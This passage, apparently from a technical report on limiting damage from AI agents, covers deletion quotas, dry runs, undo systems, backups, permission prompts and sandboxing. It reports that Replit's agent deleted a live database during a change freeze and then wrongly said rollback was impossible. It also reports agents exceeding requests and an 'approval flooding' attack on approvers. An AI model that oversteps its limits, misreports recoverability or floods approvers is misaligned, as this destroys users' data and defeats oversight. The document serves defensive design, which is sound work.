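BEGIN;
DELETE FROM bookings WHERE status = 'draft';
-- the program reads how many rows the command deleted
-- total for this run at most 50: COMMIT
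-- more than 50:                  ROLLBACK, and return an error to the model
```

If the model omits the condition on `status`, the command matches every booking and the program discards the deletion. The count may leave out related rows that the database automatically deletes from other tables, so the program may need to count those separately. Commands that remove a whole table don't return a useful count, and some databases can't reverse them in a transaction, so the agent's account should not be able to run them.

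Quotas hinder legitimate bulk work. An agent asked to remove 5,000 expired drafts would need a hundred runs under a quota of 50 deletions per run, so someone has to raise the limit for that task. As with run budgets, a scheduled agent also needs a daily quota, since twenty runs a day could delete 1,000 records. Quotas also don't account for the importance of each record, so an agent could delete the record of the company's largest customer without exceeding its limit.

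Rate limits are less disruptive because they delay bulk work without blocking it. They help when someone is watching the agent. At one deletion every ten seconds, a person who notices after ten minutes has lost 60 records instead of 3,000.

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. Cloud services such as AWS offer this for some commands. Railway similarly collects infrastructure changes and shows them for review before any take effect. The preview can go out of date if the data changes before the real command runs. It also helps only if someone checks it, though a program can do part of the checking. For example, the harness could refuse any deletion whose dry run matches more than 50 records.

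Docker's agent software estimates a shell command's effect from the command itself, labeling it safe, destructive or unknown, and assigns destructive commands a blast radius. It also labels commands that the agent starts in the background, so the agent can't avoid a confirmation by running a command there. Many ordinary commands, such as `npm run dev`, count as unknown and cause a prompt in the stricter modes. If the user answers "always allow," the permission covers any command with the same first word, so approving `npm test` also matches `npm publish`.

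### Undoing an action

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how undo could replace some of this checking. They argue that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will perform it. An agent could therefore act first and let the user review the result, if the user can reverse the action or knows in advance how much damage it could do. They call these protections undo and damage confinement.

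The GoEX system offers two ways to undo changes to databases and files. In reversal, a language model writes a second command that cancels the original. In versioning, the system saves the earlier state and restores it.

Reversal lets other people keep using the database in the meantime, but the model may write the wrong command. Some actions also have no reverse. Take this one:

```
UPDATE customers SET discount = 0 WHERE region = 'North';
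```

Once a command has overwritten a set of discounts, no later command can work out the old values, so the system has to save them beforehand. GoEX tests each reversal in a container, on a small mock database that the model also creates, so the test could miss a problem that appears only in the real data. With versioning in GoEX, the database itself guarantees that changes can be undone, because the system leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects it. Other users may have to wait while it is open.

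GoEX restricts access to actions that can't be undone. For instance, an assistant may read a user's email but not send any. The system also releases only the credentials a request needs, which it identifies by searching the user's prompt for the service's name. This method is crude, since a prompt can mention a service the agent has no reason to use. *GoEX* is a design paper and doesn't measure how often recovery works.

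Later systems measure recovery, but each covers a narrow case. *Cordon* (2026) treats a series of tool calls as one transaction and holds back their effects until it ends. A rollback took a median of only 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, which used scripted actions instead of a model.

It is much harder to undo one change while keeping the valid work that came after it. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this with changes that agents made to their own harnesses. Its method removed an earlier change and preserved a later one in 243 of 300 cases when the two affected different parts of the harness, but in only 131 of 300 when both affected the same part. Restoring a full snapshot always fails this test because it also erases the later change. A company that restores last night's backup of its customer database would likewise lose this morning's orders, although the success rates measured on harnesses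 may not carry over to databases.

Undo also depends on what the system saved. Claude Code's file snapshots miss changes made by shell commands. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose first undo feature missed them too. The developers added a second one that uses Git, the standard version-control program, to save the project at every step that modifies files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that by default takes a snapshot after each command. The agent can return to an earlier state and go forward again if that was a mistake.

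The snapshots in *AgentRewind* (2026) do not cover network requests or calls to outside services, so a rewind cannot undo them. If the agent's workspace is itself a Git repository, a rewind restores the files but not the repository's history, so commits made by mistake remain. Only 2 of the 82 test tasks used a repository as the workspace, and 76 had no repository, whereas coding agents normally work inside one.

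Developers may not know which of their agent's tool calls can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the tool's own labels implied a different class from theirs. Their classes are also uncertain, because a single reviewer, working with AI assistance, approved 148 ratings and only 75 of those matched the registry. A developer is better off running each important action in a test system and trying to reverse it.

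The agent's opinion about recovery cannot replace such a test. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit then separated development from production databases and improved its rollback system. A rollback still leaves databases unchanged by default, and restoring the production database to an earlier moment requires a separate procedure.

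Restoring from a backup loses any data added since it was made, so the interval between backups determines how much can be lost. A business that takes 20 bookings an hour loses at most about 20 if it saves a snapshot every hour, but about 43,000 if its latest backup is 90 days old. The backups also need different credentials from the data, since an agent with a token that can delete both could destroy the backups along with the data.

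Some effects can't be undone. A recipient can't unread an email, and nobody can recall customer data that a stranger has copied. A company can replace a leaked password but not a leaked medical history. A refund compensates the customer without restoring the original state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded had any rollback mechanism, and none scored the undoing of outside effects after an agent's authority had lapsed. For messages, the best available protection is a delay. If the harness holds each outgoing email for ten minutes, a person who checks the queue in that time can still cancel it.

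### What approvals cost, and what a sandbox saves

It makes sense to require approval for actions that cannot be undone, as long as the requests are rare enough that people keep reading them. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because careful users would approve the same share if 93% of the actions were fine.

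The independent evidence is more direct but small. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 participants, only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat them as signs of trust. The study also found that agents did more than users had asked while staying inside the permitted workspace, where no prompt would appear.

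An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending so many requests that the approver eventually accepts a harmful one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this attack, called approval flooding, on simulated approvers. Without a limit on the number of prompts, the attack always worked against one kind of simulated approver. With a limit, it still worked in 45% to 60% of trials under most designs. The agents also completed all 97 ordinary tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. However, the simulated approvers never got tired of real work or stepped away from it, so the test doesn't show how much the prompts would burden a person.

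Better permission prompts can help a little. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes a system that limits every "Always Allow" to a set boundary, such as a single project folder. Participants chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often with these limits as with the ordinary design, in which the button allowed everything the tool could do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

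Another option is to let a model approve routine actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks each risky action against what the user asked for. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the PR's history. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but advises against using it to replace careful review of critical systems.

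In Anthropic's internal use in 2025, sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Each company measured its own product and counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, repeats Anthropic's figure without testing it and adds that a sandbox keeps risk bounded only if it is configured correctly.

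The reduction in prompts matters most when nobody is at the keyboard. Suppose a long run would trigger 50 prompts, and a person takes two minutes to notice each one and 15 seconds to answer it. The agent would spend almost two hours waiting. With 84% fewer prompts, it would wait 18 minutes. Overnight, a single prompt can stop the work until morning.

Anthropic calls sandboxes high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The tightest design, used when Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, limits usefulness most. The code runs in a temporary container with no access to the user's files, so Claude can do little damage but can't work on a project stored on the user's computer.

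A team can reasonably let the agent work unattended on anything that stays inside the sandbox and that the team has already restored from a snapshot, and have it ask a person about the rest. Claude Code's auto mode similarly allows edits inside the project without a check because the user can review them through version control. Before relying on the boundary, the team should test it from inside the agent's environment with harmless attempts to write a file outside the project, contact an unapproved site and delete 51 records from a test database where the limit is 50 deletions.
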